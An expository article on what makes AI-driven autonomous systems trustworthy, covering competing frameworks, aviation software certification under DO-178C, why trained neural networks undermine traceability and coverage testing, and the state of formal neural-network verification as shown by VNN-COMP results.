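# Trustworthy AI-driven autonomous systems: how verification, certification, explainability and adaptability relate

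## The four properties and the frameworks that list them

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless cars, household robots, spacecraft and small uncrewed aircraft. Many of these systems now act on the output of components trained on data rather than programmed by hand, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. Four properties come up repeatedly in discussions of when people may rely on such systems. Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that the system meets the rules for a given use. Explainability is the degree to which people who need correct and usable reasons for what the system did can get them. Adaptability is the system's ability to change its behaviour after deployment in response to new conditions, faults or data.

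Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels across a city with a drone steered by a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers whose values are set by training. Wind changes abruptly between buildings, and other drones cross the route. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) singles out the difficulty of specifying what such a drone should do in situations beyond the limits of its training. A thousand uneventful flights would be some reason to rely on the drone, though mostly in similar weather. The company could also offer test results, a permit from the aviation authority, a log from which an investigator can work out why the drone swerved, or a demonstration that it lands safely after losing a motor. Each would be some evidence, but they are not interchangeable, and the value of the permit depends on what the authority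 examined before granting it.

### The basic terms

Authors disagree about what makes a system autonomous. *Towards a Framework for Certification* (2020) applies the word to any computational system that can make its own decisions, or take its own actions, without human supervision or control. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, 2021), the British public research funder, described autonomous systems as acting independently of people, or alongside them, by "sensing, reasoning and adapting". Under UKRI's definition, a system needs some adaptability to be autonomous. A drone that followed fixed rules without supervision would meet the 2020 definition but perhaps not UKRI's.

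Autonomy does not require learning, either. In *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026) note that an autopilot running on hand-written rules is autonomous without artificial intelligence, while a recommendation engine uses it but is not autonomous.

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Inalhan (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomy*, describes a simple one, a network that estimates an airliner's fuel flow from altitude, mass, speed and air temperature. On Boeing 737 flights not used in training, the network was off by 2.27 per cent on average. BADA, a widely used family of aircraft performance models, was off by 6.99 per cent, though a conventional model with an updated correction factor was off by only 2.45 per cent. Inalhan also asked what the network would output in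 flight conditions missing from the data, which these error figures don't measure. To address this, he built a physical equation for fuel flow into the training and added a penalty for negative predictions.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions that engineers designed it for. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses that term only for the learned component and uses "operational domain" for the system around it. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes the domain as a set of parameters, each with a range and a distribution, where the range of one may depend on the value of another. For the drone, these might be wind speed, light and rain, with a lower wind limit when it rains. EASA calls data a "novelty" if it falls inside every listed range but the engineers would have excluded it had they thought of one more parameter. For example, if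 nobody listed smoke, a drone flying past a burning warehouse could be within all its limits but in conditions that nobody prepared it for.

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, and trustworthiness is the property of the system that would justify it. Máté and colleagues note that either can exist without the other. People may avoid a sound system because they cannot assess it, or depend on an unsound one. This is why there is interest in calibration, which means bringing a person's trust into line with what the system can do. According to the University of Southampton's *Centre for trustworthy autonomous systems*, the hub of Britain's research programme on the subject was to help develop systems that were both "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice".

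Some definitions don't separate trustworthiness from whatever leads people to trust a system. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) defines a trustworthiness quality as a property that "promotes reliance or enables adoption" in the view of the system's stakeholders. Taken literally, this would include a reassuring voice, although the paper also calls for objective assessment against standards, which would presumably exclude it.

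Verification is paired with validation, which means showing that the stated requirements are the right ones for the intended use. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. An engineer has to turn that into distances and speeds. Verification can show that a driverless car keeps to those numbers, while validation checks whether they serve the rule's purpose. Engineers use "assurance" to mean all the verification and validation work and evidence that justify confidence in a system.

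### Where the lists come from

The grouping of verification, certification, explainability and adaptability condenses longer lists that research funders, engineers and regulators drew up for their own purposes. Those lists differ, and the grouping seems to have no founding document or single author.

One of these frameworks set the structure of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems research programme. In October 2019 UKRI invited bids for seven research centres, or "nodes", each on one topic: trust, responsibility, resilience, security, functionality, verifiability, and governance and regulation. Only verifiability corresponds directly to one of the four properties. Certification would presumably have come under governance and regulation, and explainability was not a topic. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists six funded nodes, with none for responsibility.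 UKRI invited bids on that topic again in February 2021, in a separate call worth up to £3 million within the £33.7 million programme. It asked for research on how to trace responsibility for a system's decisions and failures.

A workshop of the same programme in September 2021 led to the paper by Abeywickrama and colleagues, whose list comes closest to the four properties. They write that trustworthiness can depend on explainability, accountability and understandability to different users; robustness in uncertain environments; assurance through verification and validation; confidence in the system's ability to adapt; security against attack; governance and regulation; and attention to ethics and human values. Confidence in the ability to adapt is different from adaptation itself, since a drone could retune itself after every gust without deserving that confidence.

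Cranfield University's *Towards Trustworthy AI-driven Autonomous Systems*, a project that ran from December 2021 to December 2025, combined three of the four properties. Its plan described adaptation and resilience (in single vehicles and in fleets), explainable AI, and "dynamic" verification and validation as critical. Inalhan, a professor at Cranfield, had presented nearly the same trio in August 2021. In his version, adaptation was largely about security: a vehicle has to change its control decisions when someone jams its signals or when it loses an actuator. Neither version includes certification by an authority. The project did plan to produce real-time "certificates" of feasibility, safety and performance, but these are guarantees that a computer works out during operation, not approvals from a regulator.

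Regulators group these properties differently. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September 2026, EASA (2026) based trustworthiness on four themes: AI assurance, including data management; transparency and explainability; human oversight and human factors; and ethics and societal acceptance. Verification is part of AI assurance in this scheme. Certification is missing, probably because EASA is the body that certifies and the themes cover what it wants to know before certifying. Adaptability is also missing. EASA treats change mainly as something to control, through performance monitoring and configuration control (recording exactly which version is in service).

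EASA's list has changed over time. The 2024 concept paper had four "building blocks": a trustworthiness analysis covering safety, security and ethics; AI assurance; human factors; and safety risk mitigation, which deals with the risk that remains when nobody can fully examine how the learned component works. In an earlier version, AI assurance was the narrower "learning assurance", EASA's term for controlled steps covering data, training and the trained model, and explainability was a separate block. EASA then split explainability by audience, moving what developers, certifiers and accident investigators need into AI assurance and what pilots and air traffic controllers need into human factors.

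Chance and colleagues drew eight categories from the research literature and standards. One of them, "regulatability", includes verifiability, explainability and transparency because all three help a regulator. Adapting to new environments falls under robustness.

| List | Verification | Certification | Explainability | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI, seven research topics | Verifiability | Nearest match: governance and regulation | Not listed | Nearest match: resilience |
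| Abeywickrama and colleagues, seven factors | Assurance through verification and validation | Nearest match: governance and regulation | Explainability, accountability, understandability | Confidence in the ability to adapt |
| Cranfield University, three elements | Dynamic verification and validation | Not listed | Explainable AI | Adaptation and resilience |
| EASA, four themes | Part of AI assurance | Not listed | Transparency and explainability | Not listed |
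| Chance and colleagues, eight categories | Part of regulatability | Nearest match: regulatability | Part of regulatability | Part of robustness |

Some of the mismatch is historical. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2022) traces the vocabulary to dependable computing, cybersecurity and trustworthy AI, three research communities with limited overlap. Its four core concepts are trustworthiness, security, resilience and dependability. It therefore lists trustworthiness as one property among four, whereas most authors treat it as the sum of the listed properties.

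*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) observes that authors usually present such properties as things a trustworthy system should have all at once. EASA wants its themes considered together and not as separate checklists. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) likewise refuse to treat their five dimensions as independent checkboxes. Listing the properties does not establish whether a system can have them all. Chance and colleagues raise the possibility that maximizing some qualities will bring them into conflict.

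### A review of 128 works

Máté and colleagues investigated whether researchers agree on what makes an autonomous system trustworthy. They found 112 works by searching manually and following citations, then added 16 by screening 343 database records with the help of a language model. Because this was a rapid review, which is faster but less rigorous than a systematic review, these works are only a sample of the field.

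The works reviewed do not agree on a taxonomy of trustworthiness. Most accept that dependability, transparency and security matter, but their schemes range from five characteristics to more than forty. Those written specifically for autonomous systems tend to be too abstract to use for measurement.

Máté and colleagues give four reasons why the lists differ. Authors use "autonomous system" to mean different things, from a simple automated controller to a complex learning agent. They worry about different aspects of autonomy: the responsibility people hand over, the loss of human monitoring, the opacity of the machine, or its tendency to change. They write for different readers, and a psychologist studying users, an engineer and a regulator each want a different list. Finally, the stakes vary by field, so surgery and flight require checks that less critical applications don't need.

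Máté and colleagues propose reducing the lists to two pillars. Ability is the system's capacity to do dependably what its makers intend, and they divide it into validity, reliability, safety, security and resilience. Assessability is the extent to which people can evaluate that ability and justify their confidence in it, and it comprises transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability. The reduction is appealing because it separates how well a system works from how well people can judge whether it works. They describe their sorting of earlier works into the two pillars as an interpretation, not as proof that the field converges, and say that the model still needs empirical validation.

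Máté and colleagues use a robot vacuum cleaner as their worked example. A user wants it to cover the floor, return to its dock, free itself when stuck and, if it has a camera, keep the pictures in the house. A simple message about why it stopped is enough explanation. In the paper's account, users hardly think about safety, security or accountability, so these are left off the user's list, but they are essential to a certification agency. The agency wants documented times between failures, electrical safety under the relevant standard, a security analysis, compliance with data protection law, event logs, cleaning histories and a record of who had access to the data. For the remaining characteristics, the paper sets graded levels, such as more than 80 per cent on a coverage measure for the lowest and more than 98 per cent for the highest.

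The contrast is persuasive, though it comes from the researchers' own analysis and not from a survey of the machines' owners. It also shows how easily a discussion of trustworthiness can turn into one about trust. The user's list drops security but keeps the privacy of camera images, which depends on security. It records what users think about, which may not include everything that protects them. Máté and colleagues also suggest checking that the resulting trustworthiness scores correlate with the trust that stakeholders report. By their own distinction, however, people can trust a machine that does not deserve it, so a score that closely matched reported trust would be a good measure of trust but not necessarily of trustworthiness.

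### Four different kinds of thing

Only adaptability is really a quality that a drone might have more or less of, like range or payload. Listing it alongside verification, certification and explainability makes all four look like such qualities.

Verification is an activity that produces evidence about whether a system meets a specific requirement in the setting where it was checked. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a robotic arm for grasping space debris, which researchers checked against 20 requirements both in simulation and on a physical test rig. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.

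Certification is a decision by an institution, and it does not itself change how a drone flies. It applies to a particular system, use and body of rules, any of which can change without the others.

Whether a system is explainable depends on who needs the explanation. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with the right detail and timing, on how an application produces its results. Nearly all of these conditions depend on who receives the information. Details of a network's inner workings may be very useful to its developer but mean nothing to the pilot, who has seconds to act and needs different information.

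These three mainly concern judging the system, but how easily it can be judged depends partly on its design. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice of design as a compromise, because systems that reason with explicit symbols and rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones usually scale better. One of their cases is DAISY, a prototype that supports triage in hospital emergency departments. Its developers had it apply rules that clinicians specified, so that clinicians could examine how it reached a suggestion.

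Adaptability is a capability of the system, and using it changes the system that others are trying to assess. If the drone retrains its network each evening on the day's flights, the network it uses the next morning is different from the one described in the test report. EASA calls this online learning and excluded it from its 2024 guidance, which covers only models frozen at the time of approval.

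Adaptation can be much milder than that. Inalhan describes a helicopter flight controller that compares the aircraft's response with a reference model and corrects itself by a formula. A neural network, trained before use, sets one quantity in the formula, which is how strongly the error feeds back into the reference model. The controller's behaviour adapts in flight, but the rule for adapting stays fixed, so engineers can test it. Inalhan ran 500 simulations in which the helicopter's assumed physical properties were wrong by up to 35 per cent. Such simulations give evidence about how the controller adapts. Similar evidence is much harder to get for a network that rewrites itself in response to whatever it encounters.

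In Máté and colleagues' framework, explainability belongs to assessability, and the closest match for adaptability is resilience, which is part of ability. Verification connects these two pillars, so, as one would expect, it does not fit neatly into either. They treat formal verification as a method for measuring validity, which falls under ability, but when they classify other authors' frameworks, they place verifiability and certifiability under assessability.

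### What the four leave out

A system can have all four properties and still perform badly. Engineers could verify a drone against weak requirements, an authority could certify it under lax rules, and the drone could adapt readily and explain its collisions clearly, yet still keep hitting obstacles. The requirements and rules must therefore cover safety and reliability.

Security is the most obvious omission, since nearly every longer list includes it. It is distinct from reliability because an attacker looks for the inputs that ordinary testing would miss. EASA gives the example of someone projecting images onto a runway so that a landing aid with a machine-learned component warns the pilot of an object that is not there. Adaptability can increase the risk, since an attacker can influence what a system learns during operation by controlling some of its inputs.

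Ethics is missing for a different reason. Máté and colleagues treat privacy, fairness and ethical concerns as constraints on what the intended behaviour should be, while their two pillars concern whether the system achieves that behaviour and whether anyone can tell. For example, a rule that the drone must not film people's gardens is a choice about its purpose. Once someone has written the rule down, engineers can verify compliance as they would for any other requirement, but deciding to write it down belongs to validation at the earliest, and often to politics.

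The four properties also leave out the people around the system. EASA treats human oversight as a separate theme and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough; the person needs training, clear responsibility, and a workable way to override the system and recover. None of the four properties determines who is responsible for harm, a topic UKRI had to fund separately. An explanation may show why the drone came down on a parked car, but not whether the operator, the manufacturer or the authority that approved it should pay for the damage.

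## How conventional software is assured, and what learned components break

Engineers can test a simple piece of aircraft equipment in every state it can be in. Equipment with complex functions has too many states for that, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, instead accepts "development assurance", a set of planned steps, each with checks and records, intended to keep mistakes out of the product. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets the rigour of these steps according to how much harm a malfunction could do. Much of the difficulty with learned components arises because the steps were devised for software that people write by hand.

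### From hazard to frozen code

The work begins before anyone writes software. Safety engineers consider what would happen if one of the aircraft's functions stopped or malfunctioned, and put each failure into one of five classes by severity. The worst, catastrophic, means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

The same technology can fall into several classes. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) analyses an experimental system that uses neural networks to recognise lamps connected to an aircraft's computers. If the system recognises no lamps, there is no safety effect for ordinary cabin lighting, but for emergency lighting the failure is hazardous, the second-worst class. If the system mistakes another device for a lamp and powers it, the result could be a fire, which is catastrophic. These classifications don't depend on how the recognition works, so this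 first step applies to learned components largely unchanged.

The class determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously engineers must develop the software. The rules for software come from DO-178C, a standard published by the American body RTCA and, as ED-12C, by its European counterpart EUROCAE. The first edition dates from 1982 and the current one from 2011. DO-178C has five levels, A to E, one for each class.

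| Worst effect of failure | Allowed frequency per flight hour | Software level | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion or less | A | Every condition, shown to matter independently |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million or less | B | Every decision, with each outcome |
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C | Every statement |
| Minor | About 1 in 1,000 or less (no calculation needed) | D | No requirement |
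| No safety effect | No limit | E | No requirement |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde to do better than that, which meant less than one such accident in ten million hours. Analysing every hazard and adding up the results proved impractical, so they assumed at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

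10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody confirms the figure by test flying. Engineers calculate it from component failure rates. The FAA also says that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and it applies such figures only to "statistically controllable" hazards, such as a worn pump. This excludes programming mistakes, because they are present in every copy of the software from the first flight.

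Level A means that developers carried out the most demanding set of checks. Nobody measures the resulting code against the target of one failure in a billion hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) therefore goes too far, where software is concerned, when it cites the target as proof that highly complex systems can meet a verifiable numerical threshold.

The FAA's *AC 20-115D*, which recognises DO-178C, describes DO-178C as setting out objectives, activities that would meet them, and evidence that they have been met. Developers may substitute other activities if the authority agrees. At the upper assurance levels, they refine the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into detailed low-level ones, and finally into code.

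For the parcel drone, a high-level requirement might be that it descends if it is airborne and either its battery is low or it has lost its radio link. Low-level requirements would specify what counts as low, which sensor to read and how often. A programmer then writes the code. The developers also establish traceability by recording links from each requirement to its code and tests, and from each piece of code back to a requirement.

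Testers write their tests from the requirements and then check how much of the code those tests ran, which is called structural coverage. At level A the measure is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. According to *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), its core idea is that tests must cover every factor that contributes to a choice. For the drone's rule, four tests are enough:

| Airborne | Battery low | Link lost | Descends |
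|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in whether the drone is airborne, and their outcomes differ, so that condition affects the result. The first and third rows show the same for the battery, and the last two for the link. Testing every combination would take eight tests here and over a million for a decision with 20 conditions, where MC/DC might need only 21. Holloway describes MC/DC as a compromise in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*. The committee wanted developers to explore all the logic in level A software but knew that exhaustive testing was impractical, so it borrowed a hardware-testing method that three aircraft programmes had tried.

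If the tests leave some code unexecuted, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something that nobody asked for. The last possibility is the most worrying and is a large part of why engineers measure coverage.

Finally, the developer freezes the approved version and keeps it under configuration control. As Luettig and colleagues note, changing the software afterwards triggers re-certification.

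ISO 26262 sets out a similar process for cars. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) calls it one of the most influential of nearly 900 ISO automotive standards. It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, and its 12 parts were last updated in 2018. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in situations where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it. For a driverless car, they can rely little on a driver to avoid the harm. The three ratings give an integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest, whereas A is the strictest in aviation.

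### What training breaks

This process rests on several assumptions, and a trained network undermines all of them. It assumes that people can write down the required behaviour and trace each requirement into the code, and that running all the code exercises its behaviour. It also assumes that a test result is evidence of how the software will handle similar inputs, and that software that was correct when approved stays correct in service.

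Nobody can write a pixel-by-pixel rule for what a power line looks like, so developers collect labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs fit the labels. Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues write in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* that the data "(invisibly) contains the requirements". The drone's developers can still write a high-level requirement to detect cables at 50 metres, but the detailed requirements below it are missing. If none of the pictures shows a crane cable against a grey sky, the network may never learn to avoid one. The developers would have left that case out unintentionally, and reviewers would have no document in which to notice the gap.

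Traceability fails for a related reason. A network's behaviour is stored mainly in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes linking particular weights to particular functions as practically impossible. Treating the weights as a configuration file doesn't help, because DO-178C would then require developers to verify all the behaviour the file produces, which is feasible for a small table of settings but not for a large network.

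Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to meet the standard at level D. They treat training as part of system design and give the finished network to the software team as a set of low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the missing links don't prevent compliance. This reading of the standard is legitimate, but it works because level D doesn't require the evidence that a network lacks. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that others have shown compatibility up to level C for a few applications, including one that classifies runway signs. They write that standard verification methods are insufficient above that level.

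The assumption about similar inputs matters because testers can try only a sample of inputs. Handwritten code can also change its output abruptly, but the threshold is usually visible in the code or its requirements, so testers can try values on either side. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) searched for cases where networks trained for the same task disagreed. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a picture of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. Unlike a threshold in handwritten code, the brightness at which the network's decision changes is not set by any line of code.

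A network's performance is also statistical. A developer can report how often it was right on a set of test pictures, but a network that is right 99 per cent of the time fails the requirement in the other 1 per cent, and nobody may know in advance which cases those are. The figure also holds only for data like the test data. Luettig and colleagues point out that changes in the environment can degrade even a perfectly built network, somewhat as wear degrades hardware. Engineers have failure statistics for hardware, but how to calculate a comparable reliability for a network is still an open research question.

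Aviation does accept some statistical performance requirements. Luettig and colleagues give the example of satellite navigation, which for some uses must be accurate to 0.124 nautical miles 95 per cent of the time. This precedent is useful but imperfect. Much of the error in satellite navigation comes from equipment and satellite positions, which engineers can model, but they have no such model of everything a camera might see.

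Redundancy is also harder to justify with learned components. Manufacturers can use different programming languages, compilers and processors for a system and its backup so that one bug doesn't disable both. But two neural networks written in different languages could still fail on the same inputs if they were trained on the same images.

### Full coverage from one test

A small example shows why structural coverage says so little about a network. Suppose a network keeps the drone on its route. Its input, x, is how many metres the drone is to the right of the route. Its output is a steering command, negative for left and positive for right. After training, it computes

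steering = 1 − tanh(x) + tanh(x − 3)

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Each tanh is one artificial neuron: it takes a weighted input, adds a constant and passes the result through the curve, known as its activation function.

A tester puts the drone 1 metre to the right. The output is −0.73, a correct turn to the left. The program has no branch that depends on the input (except possibly inside the library routine for tanh), so this one test has executed every statement. It has also achieved full decision coverage and MC/DC, because there are no decisions to cover.

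When the drone is 5 metres to the right of its route, the output is +0.96 and the drone turns further away. The same lines run in the same order as before. A programmer who made this mistake by hand would probably have written "if x is greater than 3, steer right". The test at 1 metre would not have run that line, and the coverage report would have shown the omission.

Many networks use a different activation function, ReLU, which outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a programmer writes this as an "if" statement, every neuron adds a branch, and 100 neurons allow about 10³⁰ combinations of branch outcomes. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) concludes that full MC/DC is trivial for tanh networks and intractable for ReLU networks. It is not a useful measure for either. If the processor instead computes ReLU with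 a single "maximum" instruction, the code no longer contains these branches, though the network behaves the same.

Real networks give similar results. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input executed 100 per cent of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. They proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines, which is more demanding, but Luettig and colleagues cite studies in which this measure did not cover a network's behaviour the way line counts do for ordinary code.

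### Frozen networks are normally deterministic

Lists of obstacles to certification often include non-determinism. For example, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues write in *HUCAN* that conventional certification relies on verifying deterministic systems, while AI models "may operate as non-deterministic systems". Some do, such as models that pick their output partly at random. A network that keeps learning in flight can also give different outputs for the same input on different days.

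A network with frozen weights is a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic, so it normally produces the same output for the same input. Training usually involves random choices, so training twice gives two different networks, but only one of them goes into the aircraft. Hardware can introduce small variations, for instance when parallel processors add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Engineers can largely avoid this by choosing suitable processors and fixing the order of the calculations.

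Christensen and colleagues rely on this repeatability. They trained networks to reproduce large tables of collision-avoidance advice, then ran each network on every entry. This check is useful only because the network will give the same answers in flight. In their best designs, the network was right for at least 97 per cent of entries, and a small lookup table overrides it for the rest.

Networks described as non-deterministic are often only unpredictable, meaning that engineers cannot work out what they will do without running them. The driving network would presumably steer into the guardrail every time it was given the darker picture. Engineers could therefore reproduce the fault easily once they had found it, but finding it would be just as hard.

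### When the requirements are wrong

The soundness of conventional assurance is open to question even without learned components. Its reputation rests partly on claims about its safety record. Years before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Holloway wrote that no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software error. In 2026, Levy and Perl similarly claimed that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft was due to a failure in software certified under DO-178.

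Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The aircraft had a flight-control function called MCAS, which automatically lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, as its requirements specified.

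Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The ban on single points of failure applies to catastrophic failures, so this classification allowed the design to rely on one sensor. A catastrophic classification would have ruled out that design before anyone wrote the code.

The claim therefore holds only if "software failure" means code that departs from its requirements. It is false if it means that software has never helped to bring down a certified airliner. Holloway explains that DO-178C would not catch such a case because the standard takes the safety requirements as given and checks that the software meets them. Correct software is therefore safe only if those requirements are complete and right. Before the crashes, Rushby (2016), a computer scientist at SRI, had also distinguished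 faults in implementing software from faults in its requirements, and attributed several cases to faulty requirements.

In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document their assumptions about pilot response times more clearly. The FAA's 2024 guidance therefore asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. It also says calculating the probability of crew error is not currently feasible, so this part of a safety case still depends on expert judgement, supported where necessary by simulator or flight tests.

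The record remains good evidence that the process keeps coding errors from causing crashes, but it is less clear which parts of the process are responsible. Rushby wrote of the previous edition, "We don't really know why DO-178B worked". Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C for the FAA and found it difficult to discern the reasoning that links its evidence to its conclusions. This makes it hard to judge how much safety is lost when a network lacks traceability or meaningful coverage. The loss is serious if those checks prevented most of the errors, but it may be smaller if safety came mainly from careful engineers and backup systems.

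## Verifying a learned component before deployment

Developers learn little about a neural network from code coverage and traceability, so they need other evidence that it meets its requirements. They can prove that its output stays within limits for every input in some set, or they can run it many times and estimate how often it fails. A proof is stronger evidence, but it only works for requirements that can be written as formulas. Developers can test almost any requirement, but testing takes longer when the acceptable failure rate is lower.

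### Proving a property for every input

To prove something about a network, an engineer states a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet throughout it. For the network that keeps the parcel drone on its route, the region might be every position from 1 to 5 metres to the right of the route, and the condition might be that the drone steers left. The network passed the test at 1 metre, but a verifier, a program that checks the whole region, would find that the condition fails from about 3 metres onwards. It would return a counterexample, such as the position at 5 metres, which the developers could confirm by running the network.

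No program can try every point in a region, so verifiers work with bounds. Take a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

Suppose y must not exceed 0.3 for any x between 0.4 and 0.6. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works through the network one step at a time, using the range of possible inputs to each step to bound its output. Here 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.2, and so does the second's. Adding the two maximums gives an upper bound of 0.4 on y, which is too high to prove the condition, even though y never exceeds 0.2. The bound is loose because it adds the two maximums as if they could occur together, but the first neuron reaches its maximum only at x = 0.6 and the second only at x = 0.4.

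Splitting the region at x = 0.5 solves the problem:

| Range of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The two halves cover the whole region, so the proof is complete. On larger problems, verifiers keep splitting any piece whose bound is too loose, a procedure called branch and bound.

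Tighter bounds can make the split unnecessary. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.1, so the first neuron's output is at most x − 0.4 and the second's is at most 0.6 − x. When a verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, so the sum of the two outputs is at most 0.2. The best current tools combine such linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

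Large problems are slow to verify mainly because of the splitting. A verifier can also split on whether a neuron's sum is positive or negative, but the combinations then multiply as they do in MC/DC. Good bounds rule out most of them, since a neuron whose sum is positive throughout the region needs no split. But the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponentially longer on the worst cases as networks grow.

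### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Engineers trained 45 small neural networks to replace its large lookup table. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible turn advisories. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver they used to check ten properties of these networks. Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU neurons, and split a neuron into cases only when it could not make progress otherwise. Checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

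The same properties now form 186 problems in VNN-COMP, an annual competition that has run since 2020. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many. The tools showed that the property held in 139 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 47.

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 sets. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. Nearly a third of the problems came from one set of very small sentence classifiers, which it solved completely, and without that set its share was 91 per cent. Its results on some of the other sets were:

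| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

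Levy and Perl write that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. The VGG16 result shows that this is no longer a general limit. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers have about a two-thousandth of VGG16's parameters, yet the winner could not solve 77 of their 200 cases. Their arithmetic is harder to bound than ReLU, and the designers of that set had removed the images that a simple method could settle. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result is doubtful because ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere, and a set with almost no violations is unlikely to reveal false proofs.

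The input regions are also very small. For the transformers, each pixel may change by at most one brightness level out of 255. Some VGG16 problems allow changes to only one pixel. In a set about indoor robots, the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A proof about a huge network may therefore cover very little of what a camera would record in use. The traffic-sign row is probably the most informative for a carmaker. No entrant proved any property of those networks, and the winner found counterexamples to most of the properties.

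Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, though this usually makes it less accurate. Even then, on six image classifiers trained this way, α,β-CROWN could not answer 2,994 of 60,000 questions after running for up to 1,000 seconds on each.

Verifiers have bugs of their own. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result, with one from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place. Rounding can also cause problems. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so a counterexample close to the limit can appear on one computer and not on another. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be useful for the tool in second place, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The organisers recorded no errors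 against it, but a certifier would have more reason to rely on a small, well-understood checker than on a large program that an AI wrote.

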